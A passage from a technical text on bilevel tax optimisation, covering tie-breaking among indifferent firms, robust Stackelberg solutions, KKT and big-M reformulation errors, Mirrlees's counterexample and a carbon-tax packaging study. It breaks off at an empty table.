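A second check uses only the consumers' valuations. Total surplus cannot exceed the most buyers would pay for everything they might buy, which is 127,798 here. The reported welfare is 28,239 above that limit. The consumers' logarithmic terms cannot account for the difference because they are zero at these prices.

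Checking the company's revenue at the two extreme tax rates would have revealed the misplaced tie, since the company must keep all of its Coca-Cola revenue with no tax and none with a 100% tax. The text also gives the maximum untaxed revenue as 1,093,019.67, while the table gives 109,309.67. Multiplying the two prices by their quantities confirms the table's figure.

Changing the currency unit would have revealed the problem with the objective. Switching prices from whole units to cents should multiply every amount of money by a hundred and leave the relative importance of consumers and the company unchanged. In the paper's formula, revenue grows a hundredfold but the logarithm of utility stays the same. Including a unit cost of even one cent would also have shown that the recommended tax is unsafe, because at 100% the company would lose a cent on every Coca-Cola it sold.

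## When followers are indifferent or their response jumps

A leader-follower model predicts a single outcome for each tax only if every follower has exactly one best response. In the sugar-tax model, a company was indifferent at a tax rate of 100%, so welfare depended on whether it went on selling Coca-Cola. A firm can also be indifferent between two very different prices at an ordinary tax rate, if a slightly higher tax would make it switch from one to the other. A government's search for the best tax often leads to such ties.

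### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

Let *P*\*(*t*) be the set of prices that give the firm its highest profit under a tax *t*, and let *W*(*t*, *p*) be social welfare. If the set contains several prices, the government can judge the tax by the best of them or by the worst:

$$W^{\text{opt}}(t)=\max_{p\in P^*(t)}W(t,p),\qquad W^{\text{pess}}(t)=\min_{p\in P^*(t)}W(t,p).$$

The optimistic solution is the tax that maximises *W*ᵒᵖᵗ, and the pessimistic solution is the tax that maximises *W*ᵖᵉˢˢ. The two solutions coincide if the firm has only one best price under every tax.

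Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) observe that the pessimistic version is more common in game theory, while optimisation specialists prefer the optimistic one because it is simpler. According to *A Review on Bilevel Optimization* (2017), most studies solve the optimistic version for this reason. An optimistic government can choose the tax *t* and the price *p* together in one maximisation, provided that *p* is among the firm's best responses to *t*. A pessimistic government has to find the worst of these prices for each tax before it can compare taxes. Pujara and Sinha note that this effectively turns a two-level problem into a three-level one, so a three-level tax model would gain a fourth level. The usual ways of rewriting a bilevel programme as a single problem also assume optimism.

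The optimistic assumption that an indifferent follower chooses what the leader prefers has a justification besides convenience. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) point out in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* that a single indifferent follower loses nothing by doing so. But an indifferent company that resents a tax also loses nothing by choosing the price that is worst for the government.

### One rule for buyers and another for firms

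In a three-level model, buyers as well as firms can be indifferent. Suppose an untaxed firm with no production costs faces 100 buyers who value its product at 10 and 150 who value it at 5. At a price of 5, the firm earns 1,250 if the second group buys. If these indifferent buyers don't buy, the firm does better the closer its price is to 5 from below, but loses them at 5 itself. It therefore has no best price, like the seller in Chen and colleagues' two-item example, and the government has no best response to anticipate.

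The modeller therefore has to settle buyers' ties in the seller's favour. Gao and Luo build this rule into their definition of the firm's optimum, which is the highest revenue over both the firm's possible offers and the buyers' best responses to them. In symbols, with *X*\*(*p*) for the buyers' best responses to a price *p*,

$$P^*(t)=\arg\max_{p}\;\max_{x\in X^*(p)}\Pi(t,p,x).$$

The rule is harmless because the firm could get almost the same result without it by cutting its price by a cent. It favours the firm, but not necessarily the government. If each unit did external harm of 6, the government would prefer that buyers with a value of 5 not buy. It cannot assume that they won't, since the firm would then cut its price slightly and sell to them.

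When the firm is indifferent between its own options, nothing comparable determines which tie-breaking rule to use. The rule chosen can change both the best tax and the welfare the government expects from it.

### An indifferent monopolist

In the running example, a tax that takes a share *v* of the consumer price doesn't change the zero-cost monopolist's price of one half or the total surplus of 3/8, as long as the rate is below 100%. At 100%, the firm is indifferent between all prices, and total surplus is 1/2 if it gives the product away and 0 if it charges 1 or more.

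An optimistic government that maximises total surplus therefore chooses 100% and expects a surplus of 1/2. A pessimistic one chooses any lower rate and expects 3/8. Other predictions are also consistent. Game theorists usually require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is optimal after every possible earlier move, even those nobody makes. A plan to charge 0.25 at a rate of 100% meets this requirement, and it makes 100% the government's best choice, with a total surplus of 0.469. Som and colleagues give a small example that also has an equilibrium that is neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic solution.

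If the government instead maximises consumer surplus plus revenue, a pessimistic government has no best tax. Below 100% this sum is 1/8 + *v*/4, which rises towards 3/8 as the rate approaches 100%, but at 100% the worst case is 0. For any rate below 100%, a higher rate that is still below 100% would therefore be better. An optimistic government again chooses 100% and expects 1/2.

That expectation is fragile, because even a slightly lower rate gives a very different result. At 99.9%, the firm is no longer indifferent and charges one half instead of giving the product away. To move the price towards zero, the government would need another instrument, such as the tiny per-unit subsidy that made a monopolist taxed at 99% give its product away.

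### A response that jumps

Now let the government levy a per-unit tax *t* on the firm with two groups of buyers. At a price of 5 the firm sells 250 units and earns 250(5 − *t*). At a price of 10 it sells 100 units and earns 100(10 − *t*). The low price is better for the firm until the two profits are equal, at

$$1{,}250-250t=1{,}000-100t,\qquad t=\tfrac{5}{3}.$$

Above that tax, the firm doubles its price and stops serving the larger group. Total surplus falls from 1,750 (100 × 10 + 150 × 5) to 1,000, and tax revenue falls from 250*t* to 100*t*.

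| Tax | Price | Revenue | Total surplus | Profit the firm would lose at the other price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1,750 | 250 |
| 1.60 | 5 | 400 | 1,750 | 10 |
| 5/3 | 5 or 10 | 417 or 167 | 1,750 or 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 10 | 170 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 4.50 | 10 | 450 | 1,000 | 425 |

If the government needs revenue of 400, a tax of 1.60 raises it without any loss of surplus. Taxes below the jump raise at most 417, so if the government needs 450, it has to set a tax of at least 4.50. Raising the extra 50 reduces total surplus by 750, to 1,000. A government that used only the low-price formula would set a tax of 1.80, expecting to raise 450, and collect only 180.

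If the government's revenue requirement is exactly 1,250/3, or about 416.67, a tie between the follower's best responses can affect whether a tax is allowed. An optimistic government sets the tax at 5/3, expects a price of 5 and just meets the requirement. A pessimistic government expects a price of 10 and revenue of only 167 at that tax, so it has to raise the tax to about 4.17, where surplus is 1,000. Pujara and Sinha observe that constraints met by some of the follower's best responses but not others make the problem hard even to define, and that researchers often avoid them. A revenue requirement is such a constraint, and tax models almost always need one.

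The tie also matters when there is no target but revenue counts for more than private money. With a value of public funds λ, welfare is total surplus plus λ − 1 times revenue. As long as the price stays at 5, a higher tax raises revenue without changing total surplus, so the government wants to raise the tax all the way to 5/3. When λ exceeds about 2.3, it prefers to give up sales to the larger group and raise the tax to 10, where the firm earns nothing and is indifferent between selling and closing. So for every λ above 1, the government's preferred tax is at a tie.

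With λ at 1.2, the optimistic value is 1,833.3. A pessimistic government cannot reach that figure, but a tax of 1.66 gives it 1,833.0, so the tie rule matters much less here than in the case of the 100% tax. The government can remove the firm's indifference with a small concession, as the firm does with indifferent buyers. Subgame perfection also supports the optimistic assumption here. If the firm planned to charge 10 at the tie, the government would have no best tax, so the firm charges 5 there in every equilibrium.

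### When a best tax exists

Optimistic solutions exist under fairly mild conditions. Salas (2025) proves in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* that one exists if the leader chooses from a closed and bounded set, both players' objectives are continuous, and the follower's options form a closed and bounded set that varies continuously with the leader's choice. The proof relies on a limit of best responses being itself a best response. If the firm keeps charging 5 as the tax rises towards 5/3, then 5 is still one of its best responses when the tax is 5/3. A government that chooses both the tax and the price can therefore reach the limit.

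The pessimistic version also requires the converse, that every best response at the limit is close to some best response at nearby taxes. At a tax of 5/3, a price of 10 is a best response, but at slightly lower taxes the firm's only best price is 5, so worst-case welfare drops suddenly at the tie. Salas shows that this cannot happen if the constraints and the follower's objective are linear and the objective does not depend on the leader's choice. This result usually does not apply to tax models, because a per-unit tax changes the firm's profit on every unit it sells.

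In *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games*, Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026) extend both the optimistic and pessimistic cases to one leader facing several followers, each of whom may have more than one goal. An optimistic solution exists if the followers have an equilibrium after every choice the leader can make. A pessimistic solution may still not exist, even with only one follower. In their counterexample, the leader picks *z* between 0 and 1, the follower picks *x* between 0 and 1 to maximise *zx*, and the leader wants *z* − *x* to be as small as possible. For any positive *z* the follower picks 1, so the leader wants a *z* as close to 0 as possible. At 0 the follower is indifferent and might pick 0, which is the worst outcome for the leader. The 100% tax creates the same problem, because the follower becomes indifferent at exactly the rate the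 leader would like to set.

Deepan and colleagues also prove that, in a topological sense, the followers' responses vary continuously in most games that have an equilibrium. This offers limited reassurance because a government does not pick its tax at random. In the two-group market, the firm has a single best response at nearly every tax, but the government's objective leads it to one of the exceptions.

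### Rules between optimism and pessimism

If a government has some idea of what an indifferent firm will do, it can take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With a zero-cost monopolist under a 100% tax, these cases are worth 1/2 and 0 to a government that maximises consumer surplus plus revenue, so it should set the tax at 100% only if it gives the best case a weight of at least three quarters. With a lower weight, it should again approach 100% without reaching it.

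*Existence of solutions for deterministic bilevel games under a general Bayesian approach* (Salas and Svensson, 2020) studies a more general rule that Mallozzi and Morgan introduced in 1996. The leader has a belief, a probability distribution over the follower's best responses, and maximises the expected result. Optimism and pessimism are special cases in which the leader puts all the probability on the best response that is most or least favourable to the leader. The paper also defines a neutral belief, under which all best responses are equally likely.

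A neutral belief about the firm's price depends on which prices the modeller counts as possible. If a monopolist taxed at 100% is considered equally likely to choose any price from 0 to 1, the expected total surplus is 1/3. Lower tax rates can give 3/8, so a neutral government that maximises total surplus stays below 100%. If the modeller also counts prices from 1 to 2 as possible, the expected surplus at 100% falls to 1/6, even though nobody would buy at the added prices.

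Even with such beliefs, a best tax may not exist. Salas and Svensson prove existence for beliefs that change continuously with the leader's choice. In the two-group market the government's belief must jump at the tie, because the firm is certain to charge 5 just below it and 10 just above it. Unless the government is sure that the firm will charge 5 at the tie, it again wants to set the tax as close to 5/3 as possible without reaching it.

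### Several equilibria among competing firms

When several firms compete, there may be more than one possible outcome even if no firm is indifferent. Suppose two drink makers each choose between a sweet recipe and a lighter one, and the government charges a fixed tax *t* to each maker that sells the sweet recipe. If both stay sweet, each earns 10 − *t*. If both go lighter, buyers get used to the taste and each maker earns 8. If only one goes lighter, it earns 5 and its sweet rival earns 12 − *t*.

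Neither firm wants to switch to the lighter recipe alone if *t* is at most 5, or to switch back alone if *t* is at least 4. Between 4 and 5 there are therefore two equilibria, one where both firms use the sweet recipe and one where both use the lighter one. A government that wants the lighter recipe at the lowest possible tax would choose 4 if it is optimistic and slightly more than 5 if it is pessimistic. At a tax of 4, each firm earns 8 if both use the lighter recipe and 6 if both use the sweet one, so both prefer the outcome the government wants. This makes optimism at least plausible, particularly if the firms can talk to each other.

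Li and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a leader with two options faces two followers, who have two equilibria under each option. The leader gets −4 or −6 under the first option and −2 or −200 under the second. An optimistic leader takes the second option in the hope of −2. But each follower earns 1 in that equilibrium and 100 in the one that gives the leader −200, so the followers would presumably choose the latter. A single indifferent follower might do the leader a favour, but that is implausible here because each follower would give up 99. A pessimistic leader takes the first option and loses no more than 6.

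Counting only exact equilibria can also mislead the leader. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the followers have one exact equilibrium, in which they earn nothing and the leader gets 4. If followers settle for any outcome within a margin of their best response, however small, they can also reach outcomes that bring each of them almost 1, and the leader can be sure of no more than about 1. Li and colleagues therefore define the leader's guaranteed value as the limit of the worst case as the margin shrinks to zero.

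### Followers who respond only roughly optimally

Real firms do not set exactly the optimal price, because they use round numbers, avoid frequent price changes and know their customers imperfectly. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) let the follower choose any response whose payoff is less than some tolerance δ below its maximum, and have the leader prepare for whichever of these responses is worst for the leader. The leader does not need to know why the follower falls short of its optimum.

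In the two-group market, the firm loses 250 − 150*t* if it charges 10 instead of 5. The government can count on the low price only if this loss is at least the tolerance δ, so the highest safe tax is (250 − δ)/150. With δ = 10, this tax is 1.60, which is just enough to raise 400. Each additional unit of tolerance lowers the revenue the government can safely collect at the low price by about 1.67.

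Gan and colleagues prove that a robust solution always exists in games with finitely many actions, provided that the follower accepts only losses strictly smaller than δ. If the firm also accepted a loss of exactly 10, a tax of 1.60 would no longer be safe, and a government that values revenue would again want to set the tax as close to 1.60 as possible without reaching it.

For the same class of games, in which the leader can also randomise, Gan and colleagues bound how much the leader loses through robustness. Suppose that for every follower action, the leader has a strategy that makes it better for the follower than any other action by at least a margin Δ. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the leader's guarantee is then at most δ/Δ below the optimistic value, if the tolerance δ is smaller than Δ. Without such a margin, the guarantee may stay below the optimistic value even as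 δ approaches 0. The two tax examples differ in a similar way. Lowering the tax gives the firm with two groups of buyers a strict reason to charge 5, but no percentage tax gives the zero-cost monopolist a strict reason to charge nothing.

The advice to the government that wanted to approach 100% also changes if the firm tolerates slightly less than the maximum profit. The table shows consumer surplus plus revenue when the zero-cost monopolist maximises profit exactly, and in the worst case when it accepts up to 0.0001 less, which is 1/2,500 of its untaxed profit.

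| Tax as a share of the consumer price | Exact best response | Worst case with a tolerance of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3500 | 0.3338 |
| 95% | 0.3625 | 0.3392 |
| 99% | 0.3725 | 0.3176 |
| 99.9% | 0.3748 | 0.1667 |
| 100% | between 0 and 0.5 | 0 |

As the rate rises, the firm keeps less of its profit and has less reason to choose the most profitable price. At 99.9%, raising the price from 0.50 to 0.82 reduces its after-tax profit by only 0.0001. The best cautious rate is about 95%, which the government can set, unlike the limit of 100%. Salas explains that the set of nearly best responses usually changes more smoothly than the set of exactly best ones, so pessimistic solutions exist more often.

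Preparing for every possible response is a poor substitute for setting a realistic tolerance. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both the optimistic strategy and one that prepares for any action, regardless of the follower's incentives, fall short of the robust strategy by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

### What to report

A modeller should report the optimistic and pessimistic values, the taxes that produce them, and whether a tax attains each value or only approaches it. If the two values are equal or nearly equal, as with the two-group firm at a λ of 1.2, the tie rule hardly matters. If they are as far apart as 1/2 and 3/8, the modeller should tell readers that the higher figure depends on an assumption about what an indifferent firm will do.

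Even when the values are equal, small errors in the estimates can make the recommended tax raise much less than expected, so the modeller should also report how much profit the firm would lose by charging its next-best price. At a tax of 1.60, the two-group firm would lose 10 out of 850. If the second group has 147 buyers instead of 150, or values the product at 4.95 instead of 5, the firm charges 10 and tax revenue is 160 instead of 400. A tax of 1.50 raises 25 less if the estimates are right, but the firm keeps its low price as long as the second group has at least 143 buyers.

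Finally, the modeller should check whether the jump remains when buyers within each group differ. Some jumps remain even when demand is smooth, because a market with distinct groups of buyers can have one profitable price for the mass market and another for enthusiasts.

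## Computing the optimal tax

A program that searches for the best tax has to account for how the firm would set its price under each tax it considers. It can use a formula for the firm's price, solve the firm's problem for each tax, or impose equations and inequalities that the firm's best price must satisfy. The third method makes large models manageable, but it causes most of the wrong answers, because the conditions can admit prices the firm would never charge and exclude prices it would.

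### Substituting a formula

When the firm's best response has a formula, the modeller substitutes it into the government's objective and maximises the resulting function of the tax. In the running example, the firm charges (1 + *t*)/2, so tax revenue is *t*(1 − *t*)/2, which is highest at a tax of one half.

Salas solves Stackelberg's original duopoly the same way. Suppose two firms with no costs sell at a price of 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. The follower's best response is (1 − *q*₁)/2, so the leader's profit is *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/2. This is the revenue formula with *q*₁ in place of *t*, because each unit the leader sells lowers the follower's price just as a per-unit tax would. The leader sells 1/2 and earns 1/8. If both firms moved at once, each would sell 1/3 and earn 1/9.

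A formula usually holds only for some taxes. In the running example, consumer surplus is (1 − *t*)²/8 as long as the firm sells something. A program that maximised this expression over taxes from 0 to 3 would return 3, where the formula gives a surplus of 0.5 even though sales would be −1. Salas prevents this error by setting the follower's output to zero whenever the formula for output gives a negative value.

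### Solving the firm's problem at each tax

Without a formula, the program can search for the best tax by solving the followers' problem at each candidate tax and recording the resulting welfare. This works for any followers whose problem the program can solve, including competing firms, and a plot of welfare against the tax shows where welfare jumps. The main obstacle is the number of combinations when several products are taxed. Trying a hundred rates on each of five products means solving the followers' problem ten billion times.

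A search that changes the tax only in the direction that raises welfare needs far fewer steps, but it can stop at a tax that is not optimal. In the market with two groups of buyers and a value of public funds of 1.2, such a search starting at a tax of 2 would end at a tax of 10, where welfare is 1,200, although welfare is 1,833 at a tax of 5/3.

The program must also solve the firm's problem accurately, because a tiny error in profit can mean a large error in the price, as with the monopolist taxed at 99.9%.

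### Replacing the firm by its optimality conditions

For larger models, the classical approach replaces the firm's problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which require that no small permitted change in the price would raise profit. The conditions attach a multiplier to each constraint on the firm. This multiplier measures how much profit the firm would gain, per unit of loosening, if the constraint were loosened slightly.

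Kim, Leyffer and Munson (2019), in *MPEC methods for bilevel optimization problems*, assume that the follower's problem is convex whatever the leader does, which for a firm means that profit has no separate second peak. They also assume that the follower's options form a non-empty, closed and bounded set and satisfy a constraint qualification, a condition that guarantees the multipliers exist.

A small problem shows the method. In the running example, suppose the law caps the consumer price at 0.7 and the tax at 0.6, and the government wants as much revenue as possible. The firm's profit is (*p* − *t*)(1 − *p*), and its slope with respect to the price is 1 + *t* − 2*p*. With μ for the multiplier on the price cap, the programme is

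$$\max_{t,\,p,\,\mu}\; t(1-p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le t\le 0.6,\quad 0\le p\le 0.7,$$

$$1+t-2p=\mu,\qquad \mu\ge 0,\qquad \mu\,(0.7-p)=0.$$

The government now appears to choose the price as well as the tax, but the second line leaves it only the price that the firm would charge. The last equation is a complementarity constraint, which means that at least one of its two factors must be zero. That leaves two cases:

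1. **The cap has no effect on the firm (μ = 0).** The price is (1 + *t*)/2, which stays within the cap only if the tax is at most 0.4. Revenue is *t*(1 − *t*)/2, and the most the government can raise is 0.12, at a tax of 0.4.
2. **The price is at the cap (*p* = 0.7).** The multiplier is *t* − 0.4, so the tax must be at least 0.4. Revenue is 0.3*t*, and the most the government can raise is 0.18, at a tax of 0.6.

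The best tax is therefore 0.6. Without the price cap, the government could raise at most 0.125. The cap increases revenue because it stops the firm from passing on any tax above 0.4, so sales do not fall as the tax rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Branch and bound, and the choice of M

Each complementarity constraint doubles the number of cases, so thirty constraints give more than a billion. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them. The algorithm first drops the complementarity constraints, which gives an upper bound on what the government can achieve. In the small problem, the government could then pick a price of zero and seem to raise 0.6. The algorithm next splits the problem into the cases μ = 0 and *p* = 0.7, which give 0.12 and 0.18. In a larger problem, it would keep splitting and discard every branch whose upper bound fell below the best solution found so far. Pujara and Sinha note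 that the method slows down as the number of complementarity constraints grows.

Modellers often write each choice with a variable *z* that is 0 or 1 and a large constant *M*:

$$\mu\le Mz,\qquad 0.7-p\le 0.7\,(1-z).$$

If *z* is 0, the multiplier must be 0. If *z* is 1, the price must be 0.7 and the multiplier can be anything up to *M*. So *M* must be at least as large as the multiplier at the true optimum, which is 0.2 in this example. With *M* = 0.1, the program excludes taxes above 0.5, because they require a larger multiplier. It returns a tax of 0.5 and revenue of 0.15, without warning that this is not the true optimum.

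A huge *M* causes a different error, because solvers accept numbers that are almost whole. If *M* is a million and the solver treats 0.000001 as zero, the multiplier can be as large as 1 even though *z* counts as 0. At a tax of 0.6, this allows a price of 0.3 and a computed revenue of 0.42, more than twice what the government can raise.

In a real model the multipliers are unknown in advance, so a safe value of *M* is hard to find. Pujara and Sinha mention an alternative, special ordered sets, which let the modeller specify directly to the solver that at most one of the two factors may be nonzero.

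### Errors with a well-behaved firm

The firm in the small problem has a single profit peak, so its KKT conditions identify its best price exactly. But Stephan Dempe and Joydeep Dutta showed that a local optimum of the KKT version need not be a local optimum of the original problem, even if the follower's problem is convex. *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* (2019) calls this "very bad news", because solvers usually find local optima at best for nonconvex programmes like the government's.

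The error can occur when several sets of multipliers fit the same price. Suppose a second law limits the firm's margin, *p* − *t*, to 0.2. The margin limit determines the price when the tax is below 0.5, and the price cap does when it is above 0.5. At a tax of 0.5, both limits hold the price at 0.7, and their multipliers can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 0.1.

Suppose a solver arrives at a tax of 0.5 with both multipliers at 0.05. While both multipliers are positive, complementarity requires both limits to bind, which happens only at a tax of 0.5. The solver therefore can't change the tax while staying near this point, and it reports a local optimum with revenue of 0.15. But revenue is lower at 0.5 than at nearby taxes on either side, rising to 0.16 at a tax of 0.4 and 0.18 at a tax of 0.6. With multipliers of 0.1 for the cap and 0 for the margin limit, the solver could have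 moved to higher taxes.

Dempe (2017) notes that the two versions are equivalent if the solver finds global optima. That equivalence depends on the constraint qualification for the follower, which a clumsy formulation can violate. If the law fixes the price at 0.7 and a programmer writes this as (*p* − 0.7)² ≤ 0, the KKT condition becomes

$$1+t-2p=2\mu\,(p-0.7).$$

At a price of 0.7, the right side is zero for every multiplier, so the condition holds only for a tax of 0.4. The program would therefore exclude the best tax, 0.6, even though the firm has no choice of price under either tax. *Theoretical and numerical comparison of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker and value function reformulations* (2020) gives an example in which the original problem has an optimum but the KKT version does not.

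The government's programme also violates the usual constraint qualification, the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition, at every feasible point. Roughly, that condition requires that some small move from the point make all the inequalities strict. No such move exists here, because the product of μ and 0.7 − *p* must be zero, so they cannot both be positive. Standard solvers may therefore reach an optimum without detecting it.

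A common remedy is to require only that the product be at most a small number ε, then shrink ε. In the small problem, the highest revenue appears to be 0.202 when ε is 0.01 and 0.1803 when ε is 0.0001, approaching the correct 0.18. Dempe warns that in general this procedure leads to stationary points of the KKT version, where the solver can find no small improvement, and that these need not correspond to stationary points of the original problem.

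### Mirrlees's counterexample

The KKT approach fails more severely when the follower's problem has several peaks. The standard example comes from James Mirrlees, who worked on contracts between an employer and a worker whose effort the employer cannot observe. Ye and Zhu (2010), in *New necessary optimality conditions for bilevel programs*, work through its numbers. The leader chooses *x*, the follower chooses *y*, and both want their own expression to be as small as possible:

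$$\text{leader: } (x-2)^2+(y-1)^2,\qquad \text{follower: } -x\,e^{-(y+1)^2}-e^{-(y-1)^2}.$$

The leader would like *x* = 2 and *y* = 1. The follower has two attractive options for *y*, one near 1 and one near −1. It picks the one near 1 when *x* is below 1 and switches to the other when *x* is above 1, because a larger *x* makes the option near −1 more attractive. At *x* = 1 it is indifferent between 0.957 and −0.957. The leader's optimistic solution is therefore *x* = 1 with *y* = 0.957, where the leader's expression equals 1.002.

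The first-order approach replaces the follower's problem with the condition that its expression has a slope of zero, which gives

$$x=\frac{1-y}{1+y}\,e^{4y}.$$

Minimising the leader's expression subject to this equation produces three candidates, and the true optimum is not one of them.

| *x* | *y* | Leader's expression | What *y* is for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 0.895 | 0.011 | the best choice nearby, but not overall |
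| 2.19 | 0.42 | 0.37 | the worst choice nearby |
| 1.98 | −0.98 | 3.92 | the best response |
| 1 | 0.957 | 1.002 | one of two best responses (true optimum) |

A solver would report the candidate in the top row, with a value of 0.011. If the leader then chose *x* = 1.99, the follower would pick −0.98 and the leader would get 3.92. Discarding the false candidates does not help, because the only genuine one also gives 3.92. The method misses the true optimum because, under the equation, the solver can keep improving the result by raising *x* past 1, where the real follower switches to the other option.

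A firm that can serve either a mass market or a few enthusiasts has two profit peaks of this kind. With the two groups of buyers from the previous section, no price at which the firm sells satisfies the first-order condition, because the slope of profit is 250 at prices below 5 and 100 between 5 and 10.

The same mistake can create false equilibria among several firms. In an example from *Pooling problems under perfect and imperfect competition* (2021), two players choose *x*₁ and *x*₂, and each player's first-order condition is 2*x*₁*x*₂ = 0. Every pair with at least one zero satisfies both conditions, but if *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is −1, the first player has chosen the worst option available.

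First-order conditions can still work without convexity. Azevedo and Wolff (2025) find them broadly valid for the standard employer-worker problem when the employer must pay at least a minimum amount.

### Using the follower's best achievable result

Another reformulation compares the follower's result with the best it could achieve. Let *V*(*t*) be the firm's highest possible profit under a tax *t*. The program then requires

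$$(p-t)(1-p)\ge V(t).$$

Only a best response satisfies this condition, even if profit has several peaks. But computing *V* requires solving the firm's problem globally, and *V* often has kinks where the firm switches from one price to another.

Solvers also struggle with the condition itself. In the running example *V*(*t*) is (1 − *t*)²/4, and the condition simplifies to

$$\Big(p-\frac{1+t}{2}\Big)^2\le 0.$$

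This is correct, but the left side has a slope of zero at every permitted point, so a solver cannot use the slope to tell how the price responds to the tax. Ye and Zhu show that the usual constraint qualification never holds for a value-function reformulation. They therefore impose both the value-function condition and the first-order condition on Mirrlees's problem. Every best response in this problem already satisfies the first-order condition, but adding it lets the true optimum pass standard optimality tests. *Smoothing SQP methods for solving degenerate nonsmooth constrained optimization problems* (2014) solves this combined version numerically, using a smooth approximation of *V*. The algorithm starts from *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.3 and reaches *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.95759 in eight steps.

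*Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids *V* by restricting where the first-order condition applies. In Mirrlees's problem, the condition describes the follower correctly when *x* is at most 1 and *y* is at least 0.5. With those two limits added, the true optimum solves the first-order version. For a firm whose price jumps at some tax, the equivalent would be to consider only taxes up to the jump and prices near the lower of the two prices it jumps between.

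Their method requires the follower to have only one stationary response nearby on the chosen side of the solution, and that response must be a best one. Their optimality test also needs a direction in which the leader's objective does not change to first order. Mirrlees's problem has no such direction, because lowering *x* from 1 immediately makes the leader worse off, so they demonstrate the test on a modified version with two leader variables. The limits also depend on where the jump is, so the approach is better suited to testing a proposed solution than to finding one.

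### Why some tax problems stay hard

Problems with many taxes remain hard to solve however they are reformulated. In *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and its Application to Optimal Highway Pricing*, by Labbé, Marcotte and Savard, the leader sets tolls to maximise revenue, and drivers with different origins and destinations each take the cheapest route. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, although some special cases are easy.

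A single toll road is one of the easy cases. Suppose a bridge saves 100 drivers 6 euros' worth of time each and another 200 drivers 4 euros' worth each. The only tolls worth trying are 6 euros, which raises 600 euros, and 4 euros, which raises 1,200. With several toll roads, the authority cannot set the tolls one at a time, because drivers who avoid one road may switch to another, and drivers who use two care only about the sum of the tolls.

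Roch, Savard and Marcotte proved in 2005 that setting tolls to maximize revenue remains NP-hard even if all drivers have the same origin and destination. Joret proved in 2011 that even finding tolls guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to the maximum revenue is NP-hard. Bai and colleagues cite 2026 work on the hardness of problems in which the leader cannot change the follower's set of options. Setting a per-unit tax is usually a problem of this type, since the tax changes the firm's profit but not the prices it may charge.

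Adding a third level makes the problem harder to solve. If the modeller replaces the consumers' problem with its KKT conditions, the firm's problem gains complementarity constraints. These make it non-convex and violate the usual constraint qualification, so the modeller cannot safely replace the firm's problem with KKT conditions too. Even evaluating a single tax can be hard, because the firm's pricing problem is NP-hard when it sells many products. Practical three-level models therefore eliminate the consumer level first, using a demand function or, as in the sugar-tax model, a list of price points.

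### Evolutionary search and the coffee-packaging study

KKT conditions do not apply when followers make yes-or-no choices, such as whether to build a factory. Evolutionary methods, which need no slopes, keep a population of candidate policies, solve the followers' problem for each, and generate new candidates from the best ones. Pujara and Sinha recommend these methods for nonconvex or nonsmooth problems, but the methods cannot guarantee a global optimum.

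*Incorporating circular economy policies into product supply chains using bilevel optimization* uses one of these methods, particle swarm optimisation, to set a government's carbon tax and subsidies. The followers are coffee companies that package 1,000 units at the lowest cost. They choose between plastic films, rigid plastic containers and reusable glass, and between disposal methods such as landfill, incineration, glass washing and a solvent-based recycling process called STRAP. An exact solver finds their cheapest combination under each policy. The swarm updates 10 candidate policies over 200 rounds, so each run solves the companies' problem about 2,000 times. The researchers use their knowledge of the industry to choose several starting points, and report the best result.

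Three combinations matter for the findings:

| Packaging and disposal | Net cost (dollars) | Emissions (kg CO₂ equivalent) | Circularity index (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer bags, STRAP recycling | 0.93 | 64.24 | 1.28 |
| Multilayer bags, landfill | 61.52 | 49.97 | 1.18 |
| Glass containers, washing | 67.94 | 50.08 | 1.48 |

Without any policy, the companies recycle bags with STRAP. Landfill costs about 61 dollars more but emits 14.27 kg less, so the companies switch to landfill only if the carbon tax exceeds about 4.3 dollars per kilogram. The study's benchmark for a high carbon tax in 2025 is 0.10 dollars per kilogram. A subsidy of 6.1 cents per bag would have the same effect as the 4.3-dollar tax.

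If the government has no budget but can spend the tax revenue on subsidies, a tax of about 0.94 dollars is enough to make companies switch to landfill. Companies that switch get their tax back as a subsidy, so they compare the extra cost with the tax on all 64.24 kg, not just on the 14.27 kg they would avoid. For glass washing, the tax needed is about 1.05 dollars.

Dividing figures in the table gives these thresholds, which can be used to check the study's other claims. The study reports that a carbon tax alone never changes the companies' choice when the government wants to maximise circularity, because glass washing emits more than STRAP recycling. According to its own figures, glass washing emits less. The companies' response to a tax also cannot depend on the government's goal, so above 4.3 dollars they would still switch to landfill, and circularity would fall. The study is right that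 a carbon tax alone cannot lead to glass washing, but the reason is that landfill is cheaper than glass washing and emits slightly less.

Emissions from landfill and glass differ by only 0.11 kg. Glass would have the lowest emissions if the washing plant were within 15 miles instead of 65, or if 1% of the glass were lost instead of 3.13%. The government's objective also doesn't include the companies' costs. Switching from STRAP to landfill costs about $4,300 per tonne of emissions avoided, which few governments would consider worthwhile.

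### Checking a computed tax

Som and colleagues call it a daunting task to solve the follower's problem globally for every choice the leader could make. Checking a finished answer takes much less work:

1. Fix the computed tax and discard the computed price.
2. Solve the followers' problem again with a global method, such as a fine grid of prices or many different starting points.
3. Compare the firm's profit with the profit in the original answer. If the new profit is higher, the original price was not a best response.
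4. Recalculate the government's objective at the new price. If several prices are equally profitable, calculate it for the best and the worst of them.
5. Repeat the calculation for a range of other taxes, and run the original program again with a different *M* and different starting points.

The last step is necessary because a program can describe the firm correctly and still fail to find the best tax. The table applies the routine to four of the wrong answers above. The leader in Mirrlees's problem minimizes its objective, while the government in the other rows maximizes revenue.

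| Computed answer | Reported result | Result after re-solving the follower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
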